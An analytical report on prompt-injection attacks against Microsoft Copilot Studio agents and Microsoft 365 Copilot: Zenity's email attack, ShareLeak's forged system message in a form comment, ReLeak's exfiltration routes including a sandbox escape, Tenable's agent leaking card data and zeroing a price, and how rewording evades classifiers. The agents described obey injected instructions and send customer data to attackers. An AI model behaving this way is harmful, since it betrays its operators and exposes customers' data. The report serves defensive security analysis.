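| 21 February | Zenity reports that triggers expose Copilot Studio agents to prompt injection |
| 28 February | Microsoft acknowledges the report and assigns it case number 95474 |
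| 13 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| 24 April | Microsoft issues a fix and closes the case |
| 25 April | Zenity tests the fix and confirms that it works |
| 28 April | Microsoft awards Zenity a bounty of $8,000, with a rating of critical |

Microsoft's fix came 62 days after the report and 42 days after the company confirmed the behaviour. Zenity published its first article in June, after the emails it described had stopped working.

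Microsoft rated the flaw "critical" and listed its impact as information disclosure. The label reflects Microsoft's definition of a vulnerability, which it explained in the July 2025 article *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025). Developers put text into a model's input to influence its output, so Microsoft does not treat influence alone as a flaw. An injection counts as a vulnerability when it has a security impact, such as a data leak or an action the user did not intend. By that standard, the customer's line that put "pineapple" in a subject heading would probably not qualify, while the email that extracted Salesforce records clearly did. Under the same standard, Microsoft can close a case once it has stopped the harm, even if the model remains open to injection.

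Zenity's account gives Microsoft's case number but no CVE, the public identifier for a known software vulnerability. Microsoft may have assigned one, but a security team that tracks flaws by CVE could not have looked this one up from Zenity's articles. MITRE's case number would not help either, because it identifies the attack, not the flaw Microsoft repaired.

### What Zenity could tell about the fix

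Zenity's timeline records "a successful remediation", meaning that the agent no longer acted on the messages Zenity had reported. Zenity also warns in the same article that prompt injection is still possible. This warning covers the whole class of attack, including messages that nobody has written yet.

Zenity tested the old messages after the fix and found that they failed, but it supports its warning with an argument that there are too many ways to phrase an injection for any filter to catch them all. It compares the fix to adding one sample of malware to a blocklist. The article doesn't show a reworded email that worked after 24 April, and Zenity sells a product for the problem it describes. Direct evidence that Copilot Studio agents could still leak data came with ShareLeak, which researchers reported to Microsoft that November.

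Zenity is also imprecise about the kind of filter. It says its tests point to injection classifiers, and then that Microsoft had "specifically blacklisted" its message. A blocklist stops text that matches an entry, so changing a few words could be enough to get past it. A classifier estimates how much a text resembles known attacks and should catch at least some rewordings. Sending a range of reworded emails would have helped tell the two apart, but Zenity doesn't report doing so.

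In the July article, Microsoft says that when someone reports an issue to MSRC, it also looks for variants and tries to protect against the general class of issue. The article doesn't mention Copilot Studio or Zenity's case, so we can't tell from it whether Microsoft did that here.

The classifier was probably not new. Zarfati (2024) announced a public preview of Prompt Shields, Microsoft's injection classifier, for indirect attacks on 28 March 2024, almost 11 months before Zenity's report. If the April fix did use Prompt Shields, Copilot Studio may not have been applying it to emails from triggers until then, or it may have been applying it already and the classifier missed Zenity's messages until Microsoft updated it. The second possibility would be more worrying, because it would mean the attack had already got past the classifier once. Zenity's tests can't distinguish between the two.

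Microsoft does not seem to have redesigned the agents. Its later documentation still described the two settings that the attack relied on: event triggers ran with the maker's credentials, and the model filled in tool inputs by default.

### How an injection classifier works

Developers train a classifier on many examples of text, each with a label such as "injection" or "harmless". Training adjusts the classifier until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. The classifier then scores each new email, and the surrounding software can discard any email that scores above a threshold before the agent's model receives it.

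Microsoft trains Prompt Shields on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new ones appear. The classifier only detects attacks, so the application has to block the message or take some other defensive step. Firms can also send Prompt Shields alerts to Defender, Microsoft's security portal. Anyone monitoring those alerts may then notice an attacker who needs many attempts.

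If a firm receives 500 genuine customer emails a day and its classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, five customers a day would get no response, and the firm might not know why. Raising the classifier's threshold would let more of those emails through, but also more attacks.

A customer-service inbox is unusually hard for the classifier because genuine emails are full of requests. The manager at Harrow Lines might ask the firm to send her company's account history to its new accountant, whose address the firm has never seen. An attacker could ask for the same records in nearly the same words. The difference is whether the sender is entitled to the data, which a classifier cannot tell from the wording.

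Rewording an injection can also help it evade a classifier. Known injections often share features, such as a command to disregard earlier instructions, and a classifier learns to give those features high scores. An attacker can drop them and present the same demand as a routine business step. The agent's model may still carry out the demand because it is good at understanding paraphrases, the same ability that makes it useful for customer service.

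### Spotlighting and Microsoft's other layers

Microsoft combines the classifier with a technique called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. It has three versions, and each changes the incoming text in a different way:

- **Delimiting** puts a randomised marker before and after the text. The Harrow Lines email would sit between two markers.
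- **Datamarking** spreads a special character through the whole text. With a caret between words, the complaint would begin "My^March^invoice^is^wrong".
- **Encoding** converts the text into another form, such as base64, which represents it as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Capable models can still read it.

In each version, the developer's instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey anything inside the marked text. A model can lose track of ordinary markers in a long passage, so datamarking and encoding mark every part of the email to show where it came from.

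Spotlighting began as a Microsoft Research project, which Microsoft traces to a March 2024 paper. Microsoft listed it as a feature of Prompt Shields in developer guidance dated 28 April 2025, four days after the fix (Microsoft, 2025), and announced the feature at its Build conference later that year. None of this shows whether Copilot Studio marked incoming emails before the fix or as part of it.

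The technique also suits customer-service agents less well than models that summarise web pages, because an agent has to act on its customers' requests, while a summariser never needs to do what a page asks. A maker could get around this by having the agent extract only certain facts, such as the company's name and the problem, but the model would still have to read the attacker's words.

Microsoft calls both spotlighting and Prompt Shields probabilistic defences, meaning they lower the chance of a successful attack but cannot rule one out. It prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. For example, an agent without permission to open a file cannot open it, whatever a prompt tells it to do. But Microsoft describes deterministic detection of prompt injections as an open research problem, so it also tries to limit the damage from those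 that get through.

Microsoft blocks known routes for leaking data. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a model could leak data through the web address of an image, Microsoft blocked that route and later some kinds of untrusted link. It also requires a person's consent in some products. For instance, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. That check doesn't work for an agent started by email, because there is no user to ask.

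In its guidance on indirect prompt injection, Microsoft advises organisations to assume that such attacks are inevitable and to design systems that contain them. That position is closer to Zenity's than the closed case might suggest. A filter that blocks Zenity's messages fits this advice only if something else limits what the agent can do when the filter fails.

### What happens when attackers adapt

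An independent study strongly supports Zenity's claim that rewording defeats filters. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 published defences. Some were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the defences had originally shown attack success rates close to zero, often in tests that used a fixed set of known attacks.

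Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. In their search method, a language model proposed variations on an attack message, and the researchers scored each one by how well it worked, kept the best, and had the model vary those again. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a model to write attacks, and they ran a competition with more than 500 people.

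The search method produced these results against defences that apply to prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to show which parts to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Above 90% |
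| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded much less often, as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. A defence can therefore do very well against known attack messages and badly against an attacker who adapts to it. Zenity's check on 25 April used only fixed attacks, as far as its account shows.

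A rate above 95% means that the search nearly always ended with a message that worked, after discarding many that failed. It does not mean that 95 out of 100 emails would work. For an open inbox, the search's success rate is the more relevant figure because an attacker can write to it repeatedly.

The messages that got past the classifiers often looked harmless. One that got past Protect AI's classifier presented deleting a file as record-keeping required by company policy. Nasr and colleagues argue that classifiers can't flag such text without also blocking many more legitimate messages. The classifiers already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

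Combining several filters did not solve the problem either. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of attack emails and the agent's model follows the instructions in 10% of those it receives. If the two failures were independent, one attack in 200 would succeed. But an attacker doesn't have to choose emails at random. Because it looks like routine business, a message may both get past the classifier and lead the model to follow its instructions.

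The study is weaker evidence about Copilot Studio than about defences in general. Nasr and colleagues did not test Prompt Shields. The closest filter they tested was Model Armor, Google's proprietary product. They describe spotlighting only with delimiters, so their result may not hold for datamarking or encoding. Their search for attacks on the classifiers also used each classifier's verdict and confidence score, which a company would not share with a stranger emailing its customer-service inbox.

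An attacker has other ways to get feedback. In Zenity's attack, the attacker could tell that an email had worked because it produced a reply. An attacker could also build a copy of the agent, as Zenity did, and practise on it without alerting the target. Microsoft offers Prompt Shields as a separate service, so an attacker could test messages against it too, though it may not behave exactly like the filter in Copilot Studio. Detailed scores are not essential, since the study's human participants had only limited information about the defences and still produced 123 successful injections against the classifiers in the strictest setting.

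Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers. The April fix is useful for the same reasons. Anyone who copied the messages from Zenity's articles would have found that they no longer worked, and most people who try an attack they have read about probably won't spend days improving it.

### ReLeak and Microsoft's newer defences

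More recent evidence comes from *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December. It describes three ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant in programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Cato AI Labs, the part of Cato Networks that produced this work, had disclosed EchoLeak, an earlier attack on the same assistant, in June 2025.

In each case, the attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions, and the recipient did not have to open the email. When the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the assistant retrieved the email along with other material and followed the instructions. Cato calls the attacks zero-click, but unlike Zenity's, they required someone to use the assistant.

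The data then left by one of three routes:

- **An image.** Copilot put confidential information in an image's web address. When the user's browser loaded the image, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, passed the information to the attacker's server.
- **A saved document.** Copilot created a file containing a link with the data inside it. Microsoft's own background processing followed the link between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.
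- **Program code.** Copilot can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Microsoft's documentation describes as having no network access. The researchers got around the isolation and sent data straight to an outside server.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against indirect prompt injection, also called "cross-prompt injection", blocked none of the three attacks. Cato reported the attacks between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the document flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November, all on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Each flaw has a CVE, and Cato knew of no real attacks that used them.

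Cato's method resembled the adaptive search that Nasr and colleagues had used. According to *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), AI agents directed by Cato's researchers wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and used them to adjust the next attempts. ReLeak usefully complements the earlier study, which had not tested Prompt Shields or any other Microsoft product.

ReLeak also shows that variants of an attack can survive when a company blocks one route for data. Microsoft had acted against leaks through images before July 2025. Antipov notes that a later attack, SearchLeak, used a route through Bing similar to ReLeak's but needed the user to click once. Cato then found a version that needed no click.

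Not all of this applies to Copilot Studio. Its agents can also use the code interpreter, which runs code in the sandbox, but Antipov says nobody has confirmed that the ReLeak flaws affected them. Microsoft may use different filters, or different settings, in the two products. But the finding about detection does carry over. More than a year after the April fix, a persistent team could still get instructions from an email past the defences of Microsoft's main workplace assistant. The filter in Copilot Studio is unlikely to have become reliable in the meantime.

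Microsoft could close the ReLeak routes because no customer needs Copilot to hide mailbox contents in an image's address. Copilot Studio is harder to fix because blocking outgoing email for every agent would break legitimate ones, which may be why Microsoft's fix seems to have targeted incoming messages. If a reworded email gets past the filter, the agent can still send records out with its email tool, unless its maker has restricted the recipients or the firm has added a runtime check that can block the call.

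## Did customer data leave Copilot Studio agents by other routes after the fix?

Yes, customer data left Copilot Studio agents by other routes in two published tests. In November 2025, seven months after Microsoft's fix, the security company Capsule Security found that a comment typed into a web form could make an agent email customer data to an outside address. In December, Tenable published a test in which a travel-booking agent gave a chat user other customers' card details. Neither attack began with an email, so filtering the agent's inbox would not have stopped either one.

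### ShareLeak: instructions in a comment field

Capsule's attack, which it named ShareLeak, used SharePoint, which offers forms and lists as well as file sharing. A SharePoint list is a table with a row for each entry. A submitted form can start a Copilot Studio agent, just as an arriving email started Zenity's agent.

Suppose the firm that serves Harrow Lines also has a public contact form, with fields for a name, a phone number and comments, and an agent that handles each submission. The fullest account of the attack, VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), describes steps that would run like this:

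1. The attacker fills in the form and writes instructions in the comment field. The comment imitates a system message, the kind of text that normally carries the instructions of whoever set up the agent.
2. The submission reaches the agent. Copilot Studio joins the comment directly to the agent's own instructions and doesn't clean it first.
3. The model follows the comment instead of the maker's instructions. It searches the SharePoint lists it can reach and collects customer data.
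4. The agent uses Outlook, Microsoft's email service, to send the data to the attacker's address.

The stolen data included names, addresses and phone numbers, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026).

Ye and colleagues measured how models judge where a text comes from partly by how it reads, and the imitation system message exploited this weakness. Software can strip a counterfeit marker out of a comment before the model sees it, but it can't as easily remove a sentence that sounds like an instruction from the maker. Cleaning the input would probably have made the attack harder without ruling it out.

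### A different way in, the same way out

Zenity warned in its 2025 article that any untrusted data source connected to an agent could carry injected instructions, and ShareLeak supports that warning. Adversa AI lists several channels through which Copilot Studio agents accept input without mandatory authentication, including web chat, Teams, email and SharePoint forms. A firm that closed its agent's inbox to strangers after reading about the email attack would still have been exposed if another of its agents handled a public form.

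A firm can check some fields in a form, for example by rejecting a phone number that contains letters, so a form looks safer than an inbox. But the firm can't do much to check a comment field, where people are supposed to write whatever they like. Spam filters and checks for forged senders don't help either, because no email arrives.

As in the 2025 email attack, the data left through the agent's own email tool. This time it came from SharePoint instead of Salesforce, so the attack needed only Microsoft products.

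Zenity used its first two emails to learn the names of the agent's files and tools. Neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online mentions a similar step in ShareLeak. Capsule's researchers may have known what the agent was connected to, or the model may have found the lists without help. If the model found them, a real attacker would need only one form submission.

There is also no figure for how many records left. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the researchers never reached a limit, but he appears to have been talking about PipeLeak, Capsule's parallel finding in Salesforce's Agentforce.

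### The two safeguards that failed

Zenity's articles don't mention any safeguard reacting to its emails. In Capsule's test, two safeguards could have stopped the data.

One of Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent sent the data anyway. Adversa AI identifies the mechanism as the platform's built-in prompt shield, while VentureBeat and CSO Online don't name it. If Adversa AI is right, it was an injection classifier, the same kind of defence that Zenity believed Microsoft had used for the April fix.

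The classifier detected this attack, but nothing acted on the detection, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped. In the failures that Nasr and colleagues produced, by contrast, attack messages got past a classifier by looking harmless.

It isn't clear why the flag had no effect. Copilot Studio may block only messages that score above a high threshold and record the rest. It may have blocked suspicious emails but not suspicious form submissions. The flag may also have come after the agent had already started working. If the flag only alerted a security team, the team probably couldn't have acted in time to protect the data, because an agent can send data out in seconds.

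According to VentureBeat, the other safeguard, data loss prevention (DLP), never took effect because the email went through a legitimate Outlook action, which the system treated as authorised.

DLP can mean two things here. In Microsoft's business-app platform, which includes Copilot Studio, DLP policies sort connectors into groups and stop an agent from combining connectors from different groups. Many firms would put SharePoint and Outlook in the same group because staff use them together every day, and an agent could then read from SharePoint and send through Outlook. A separate kind of DLP scans the contents of messages. VentureBeat doesn't say which kind was in use, but its explanation that the action was authorised fits the connector rules better.

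The two safeguards also seem to have worked separately, since nothing in the accounts suggests that the DLP rules used the safety mechanism's flag. The mechanism had flagged a suspicious request moments before the agent tried to email customer data to an unfamiliar address. Either event alone might be innocent, but together they are strong grounds for stopping the email.

Both details come from Capsule, which sells software that inspects agents' tool calls. Microsoft's public record of the flaw confirms it existed but mentions neither safeguard.

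### From discovery to publication

Microsoft assigned ShareLeak the identifier CVE-2026-21520. The dates below come from VentureBeat's account and the official record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), whose contents Microsoft supplied.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Capsule finds the flaw and, by some accounts, reports it the same day |
| 5 December 2025 | Microsoft confirms it |
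| 30 December 2025 | Microsoft reserves a CVE number |
| 15 January 2026 | Microsoft patches Copilot Studio |
| 22 January 2026 | Microsoft publishes the CVE |
| 15 April 2026 | Capsule publishes its findings |

Microsoft patched the flaw 52 days after the discovery, compared with 62 days for the email attack. It made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft publishes CVEs for flaws of this kind only for transparency, according to a standard note in its entry for a different flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*.

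Capsule called it "highly unusual" for Microsoft to assign a CVE to a prompt injection in a platform for building agents. EchoLeak had earlier received one, but that attack targeted a finished assistant. The tracking site stack.watch lists no CVEs for Microsoft Copilot Studio in 2025. This makes it more likely that Microsoft never published one for the email attack, although, according to the site, some flaws appear under other product names.

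The CVE description states only that an attacker without an account could view sensitive information over a network. It doesn't mention forms, SharePoint or email, so a security team that read it on 22 January would not have known which agents to check. The details came out 83 days later.

VentureBeat advises firms with form-triggered agents to look for signs of theft between 24 November and 15 January. The end date makes sense, but the start date is the day Capsule found the flaw, which probably existed earlier. A firm would do better to search from the day its agent first read a public form.

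### Did the January patch fail?

Some reports say it did. The news site Claw Times wrote in its account of ShareLeak that the patch had not fully prevented data from leaving.

VentureBeat and CSO Online both report that the data left during Capsule's testing, before Capsule told Microsoft and Microsoft patched the flaw. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft's safety mechanism flagged the request, but the data left anyway. VentureBeat's headline may have led readers to think the leak came after the patch, because it mentions the patch first. VentureBeat also advises searching the period up to 15 January, which assumes that the patch closed the hole that day, and the official record lists an official fix.

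No account describes data leaving by this route after 15 January, but none describes a retest with a reworded comment either. Microsoft hasn't explained what it changed. It may have separated form text from the agent's instructions, blocked the flagged requests, or only set a filter to recognise Capsule's message. Separating the form text would be much harder to get around than such a filter.

Microsoft classed the flaw as not exploited, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), a security research company's copy of Microsoft's advisory data. The American cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 24 January. The title of OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, could give the impression that thieves used the flaw against real companies, but the entry's summary describes vulnerabilities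 that Capsule discovered.

### What the score of 7.5 measures

ShareLeak's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method for rating flaws. Microsoft answered eight questions about ShareLeak, and a formula converted the answers into the score.

| Question | Microsoft's answer | Meaning for ShareLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Network | Anywhere with internet access |
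| How complex is the attack? | Low | It needs no special conditions |
| What privileges does it need? | None | The attacker has no account with the firm |
| Does a user have to do anything? | No | The attack is zero-click |
| Does the harm extend beyond the flawed component's own authority? | No | Microsoft counted only harm within Copilot Studio's authority |
| How much confidentiality does the victim lose? | High | The attacker gets sensitive data |
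| Can the attacker change data? | No | The score includes nothing for this |
| Can the attacker make the service unavailable? | No | The score includes nothing for this |

The first four answers determine the score for ease of attack, and the last three determine the score for harm. *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), published by Croatia's national cybersecurity response team, CERT.hr, gives 3.9 for ease and 3.6 for harm, which add up to 7.5. The highest ease score the formula allows is 3.9, so by this measure no flaw is easier to attack than ShareLeak. The total is below 10 because Microsoft counted only one kind of harm, the loss of confidential data.

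The fifth answer is debatable, because the agent took data from SharePoint and sent it through Outlook, so the harm arguably spread beyond Copilot Studio. If that answer is changed to "yes" and the others stay the same, the formula gives 8.6.

Zenity left open how often such attacks work, but Microsoft rated ShareLeak's complexity "low", which under the CVSS rules means that an attacker can expect repeatable success. That rating is a judgement, not a measured success rate. The score also doesn't reflect how many records an agent can reach, because that depends on the connections each maker sets up.

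Other ratings of the same flaw differ because they measure different things. Microsoft rated it "critical" on its own scale, as it did the email attack, while a CVSS score of 7.5 counts as "high". CISA described the technical impact as "total", its term for a flaw that gives an attacker full control of the software or all of its information. STAR Labs also gives an adjusted CVSS score of 6.5, lower because a fix exists and nobody has published working attack code.

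### A travel agent that gave away card details

Microsoft's answers did not account for an attacker who changes data. Tenable had shown in its test that an attacker can also use prompts to make a Copilot Studio agent do this.

The company's researchers built an agent that let customers book trips, change their reservations and ask about extras such as a spa day. They filled a SharePoint file with invented customers and card numbers. The agent had strict instructions to verify a customer's identity before sharing any information or changing a booking, SecurityBrief reported.

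The researchers asked the agent in a chat which tools it had, and it refused to answer. They then used a variant of a known injection to phrase the request as though it were part of the agent's own instructions, and the agent listed and described every action it could perform. Zenity's second email had produced a similar list.

Tenable's researchers got customers' card details just by asking the agent for reservations 23 to 25. SharePoint has separate actions for fetching one item and fetching several, and Tenable had given the agent only the first so that a customer could see one reservation at a time. The agent ran that action three times and returned all three customers' records, including card details, in one message.

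The researchers also used an injected instruction to make the agent change the price of a holiday from $1,000 to $0. The agent had permission to update reservations so that customers could change their travel dates and the number of guests, but that permission covered every field, including the price.

### One record at a time is not much of a limit

Tenable's test shows that limiting a tool to one record per call does little to prevent bulk theft if the model can call the tool without limit. In the test, nothing restricted the number of calls or checked whose reservation the model was requesting.

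The same would probably be true of the agent that handled the Harrow Lines complaint. If its Salesforce tool returned only one account per call, an attacker could still name several accounts in one email and have the agent look up each one. The attacker wouldn't have to guess the names, because they are in the accounts file that Zenity extracted with its third email. Each record would take an extra step, so the agent would eventually run out of room or time. Tenable didn't report where that limit is, and its published example stops at three records.

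The theft was easier because the reservation numbers were short and sequential, so anyone with a booking could guess the numbers on either side of their own. Long random numbers would have made guessing impractical, but the agent would still have given a record to anyone who had its number.

The rule about verifying identity was only in the agent's written instructions, and SharePoint didn't enforce it. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the result to overly broad permissions and ambiguous actions, both of which the agent's maker chose. Tenable's five recommendations, which include splitting up data stores and limiting which fields an agent can edit, are all for organisations that build agents. Tenable's post mentions no patch from Microsoft, so an agent with the same permissions and the same kind of instructions could have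 the same weakness today.

### How the chat attack differs

In Tenable's test, the agent returned the data in an ordinary chat reply. Restricting the agent to internal email would have kept the records inside the organization in both the email attack and ShareLeak, but it would have made no difference in this test.

Requiring people to sign in before they chat wouldn't keep out a determined attacker, because anyone can become a travel company's customer by booking a trip. Signing in protects the other customers only if the system also uses the sign-in to limit which reservations the agent can open.

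A chat also lets an attacker adjust to each answer, as Tenable's researchers did when the agent refused to list its tools. According to VentureBeat, Capsule's research documented an attack that spreads the instructions over several messages. Each message looks harmless, so a filter that checks one message at a time would miss the attack, which can be detected only by reading the whole conversation.

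## How much does a test on a replica say about real organisations?

Zenity and Tenable both attacked agents they had built themselves, so neither test took records from a real company. Zenity's result is good evidence about agents built to the same design, but much weaker evidence about McKinsey's agent, because neither McKinsey nor Microsoft has published that agent's security settings.

### What the copy shared with the original

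Zenity says its copy was a simplified version of McKinsey's agent with the "same mechanics, same tools". Zenity worked from Microsoft's video, and nothing in its articles suggests that it had access to McKinsey's system.

| Part | McKinsey's agent, as shown in public | Zenity's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An email from a client | Any email to the inbox |
| Task | Choose a suitable consultant from past engagements | Look up the representative for an account |
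| Customer data | Several databases | One Salesforce test account |
| Outgoing email | To the consultant, and possibly to clients | To any address |
| If a step fails | Passes the request to a person | Not described |

The attack relied on the email trigger, access to customer data and the email tool, and both agents had all three in some form. The simplifications mostly affected how much data there was to steal. With several databases, an attacker might have needed more emails to get everything, but there would also have been more data to take.

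The biggest doubt is whether any email could trigger McKinsey's agent. Zenity states that it could, but cites only the video. A video can show an email starting an agent without showing a mail filter that had already removed suspicious messages, or a rule about which senders the agent accepted. It also isn't clear whether McKinsey's pilot ran on live client email or on samples. Microsoft wrote in October 2024 that McKinsey "is creating" the agent, so the settings in the demonstration may not have been final.

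### Protections a real deployment might add

At the same launch, Microsoft said that Copilot Studio came with data loss prevention measures and a strategy for reducing risks such as prompt injection. Zenity built its copy on the same platform a few months later, so any protections Microsoft applied automatically to every agent were probably present in the test, and they did not stop the emails. McKinsey would have needed additional protections to stop them.

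A real organisation may have protections that the replica lacked. It could quarantine suspicious messages before they reach the agent, give the agent a CRM account that can open only a few clients' records, or have an employee approve outgoing emails. Zenity doesn't say which optional protections it switched on, so the test can't show how an agent with several of them would have performed.

The one extra safeguard ITPro reported was handing failed steps to a person. This probably would not have helped, because every step in Zenity's attack worked.

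Even a large consultancy may not have had its security staff check such an agent. In a February post on agent security, Microsoft (2026) describes a support employee who connects a help-desk agent to a customer database and turns off the sign-in requirement. The agent goes live without an alert or a review. Microsoft adds that readers might be surprised how common such agents are.

### Do real firms build agents like this?

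The same Microsoft post is the best evidence that Zenity's test applies to real organisations. It lists ten common misconfigurations that Microsoft observes in customers' agents, including one that could let an agent leak data by email. Microsoft's explanation of how the leak would happen closely matches Zenity's attack. Microsoft says makers often add email tools for testing or notifications without restricting the recipient.

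Microsoft also provides searches that help security teams find these agents. One looks for agents in which the model fills in the details of an email, and another looks for agents that write to external mailboxes. The post doesn't report how many agents the searches have found, or how many of those also read mail from strangers and have access to a CRM. Microsoft recommends its own security product, Defender, as part of the remedy, so it has something to sell here too. Still, a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in how customers use its platform.

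Researchers have also obtained real data from a company's agent, though not by email. Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon*, an article on finding public agents, shows a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company that the researchers found in a Copilot Studio agent. An agent can give out such files when its maker uploads them directly and lets people chat without signing in. Zenity Labs says it contacted the affected firms when it found clear exposures of this kind and could identify someone to tell.

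### Has anyone stolen records this way?

As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a criminal stealing customer records by emailing a Copilot Studio agent. The known cases are researchers' tests.

McKinsey does not appear to have commented on Zenity's test. A Microsoft spokesperson thanked Zenity for reporting the techniques responsibly and said the behaviour "is no longer effective", according to a news summary on wizcazea.pages.dev that quotes the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson did not say whether anyone had used the techniques before the fix.

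The lack of reported thefts is only modestly reassuring. A firm might never notice such a theft, and one that did might not say publicly how the data got out. Zenity's attack was also possible for an unknown period before April 2025, and few people would have known to look for it then.

Criminals stole Salesforce data in 2025 using simpler methods than attacking an agent. Mitchell describes two cases from that August. At the software company Workday, attackers posed as human resources or IT staff and got information from a CRM that Bleeping Computer identified as Salesforce. At Google, they persuaded administrators to install a fake version of Salesforce's data-export program. Both attacks depended on deceiving an employee, which emailing an agent doesn't require, so that method could become attractive once criminals know how to find suitable agents.

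Attackers appear to be interested in prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers two investigations from April 2026, by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google used a collection of 2 to 3 billion web pages crawled each month, and Forcepoint searched public websites for phrases typical of injections. Both found real instructions planted for AI agents. Neither search covered company inboxes, so they could not have detected an attack like Zenity's. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents.

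### Where the figure of 3,000 agents comes from

Press coverage of the test often included a count of exposed agents, which made the danger sound widespread and quantified. In its August 2025 press release, Zenity said it had found "over 3,000 of these agents in the wild" that could reveal their internal tools. Mitchell gives the number as over 3,500 and describes the agents as wide open to similar prompt injections, which is a stronger claim. Neither explains how Zenity counted the agents. The difference between the two numbers might reflect a later scan or rounding.

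The summary on wizcazea.pages.dev says at one point that Copilot Studio "leaked CRM databases from over 3,000 agents". That is wrong. In Zenity's test, the CRM records leaked from one agent, which Zenity had built.

The count probably came from the kind of scan that Zenity had been running since 2024. Its tool, CopilotHunter, needs no password or other access to the firms it scans, according to Zenity's *Assess your risk from AI apps, copilots, agents, and bots*. *Agentic Recon* explains the method. Copilot Studio gives each agent a demonstration web page whose address combines an identifier for the organisation's environment, a short prefix and the agent's name. Outsiders can often work out the identifier from the firm's public web domain. The default prefix has only three variable characters, giving 46,656 combinations of letters and digits, and many makers give their agents predictable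 names.

The scanning software tries likely addresses, and the responses from Microsoft's servers show whether an agent exists and whether it will chat with someone who hasn't signed in. If it will, researchers can then ask it what tools and files it has.

The number of bots differs greatly between steps of this process. Zenity's Michael Bargury spoke of tens of thousands of open bots in Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy*, which covered his August 2024 talk, and then described testing them to find out which would respond to him. *Agentic Recon* also reports tens of thousands of bots, but only "thousands" that the researchers could explore. The summary in *Total Recon* of a later talk by Efrat and Ben Chaim (2026) gives tens of thousands of agents, with thousands needing no sign-in, but that total includes agents on OpenAI's and other platforms.

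An agent that strangers can reach can't necessarily leak a CRM. Suppose the firm that serves Harrow Lines has a chat agent on its website that answers questions about opening hours. The scan would count that agent if it accepted anonymous visitors, even though it had no customer records and couldn't send email. Zenity Labs says that finding a public agent is not necessarily evidence of a vulnerability. It found some open agents with business tools, but it doesn't say how many could both read customer records and send them out.

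The count could also miss the agents most like Zenity's replica, because the scan looks for public chat and the attack arrived by email. If the firm's complaints agent required employees to sign in before chatting but still read every incoming email, the scan would class it as closed. The number of agents open to the email attack could therefore be far below 3,000 or well above it.

*Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue*, a post on Zenity's product blog, cites a Microsoft figure of more than 230,000 organisations using Copilot Studio. Even if each of the 3,000 agents belonged to a different organisation, only about 1.3% of those organisations would have one. Microsoft has changed the default since Bargury's 2024 talk so that new agents require users to sign in, which should reduce the number left open by accident.

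### A badly configured agent or a faulty platform?

Zenity has blamed both the platforms and the agent's configuration. Its research articles say that agents aren't safe even when makers build them correctly, and that the platforms' security falls well short. Its product blog calls the agent in the demonstration "misconfigured", because anonymous users could trigger it and it had privileged access. The blog also lists unauthenticated chat among the faults, although the published attack used email. The post announced Zenity's collaboration with Copilot Studio, so blaming the agent's settings would have suited both Zenity and Microsoft.

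There is a reasonable case for blaming the agent's maker, who chose or accepted the open inbox, the broad access to customer records and the unrestricted email tool. Microsoft's February post similarly classes agents that can leak data by email as misconfigured.

But that post also shows how hard it was for a maker to avoid these mistakes. Another of its ten misconfigurations is an agent that runs on its maker's credentials, but event triggers had no other option when Zenity ran its test. A maker could have changed the default that left the recipient field open, but could hardly have blocked new customers from emailing a customer-service inbox.

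Microsoft's conduct supports the view that the platform was at fault. It had promoted this design as an example to follow. When Zenity reported the problem, Microsoft rated it critical, paid a bounty and changed the service. If Microsoft had considered it purely a customer's mistake, it could have replied with advice on settings. According to Zenity's press release, several other companies declined to fix the AgentFlayer attacks on their products, saying the products were working as intended.

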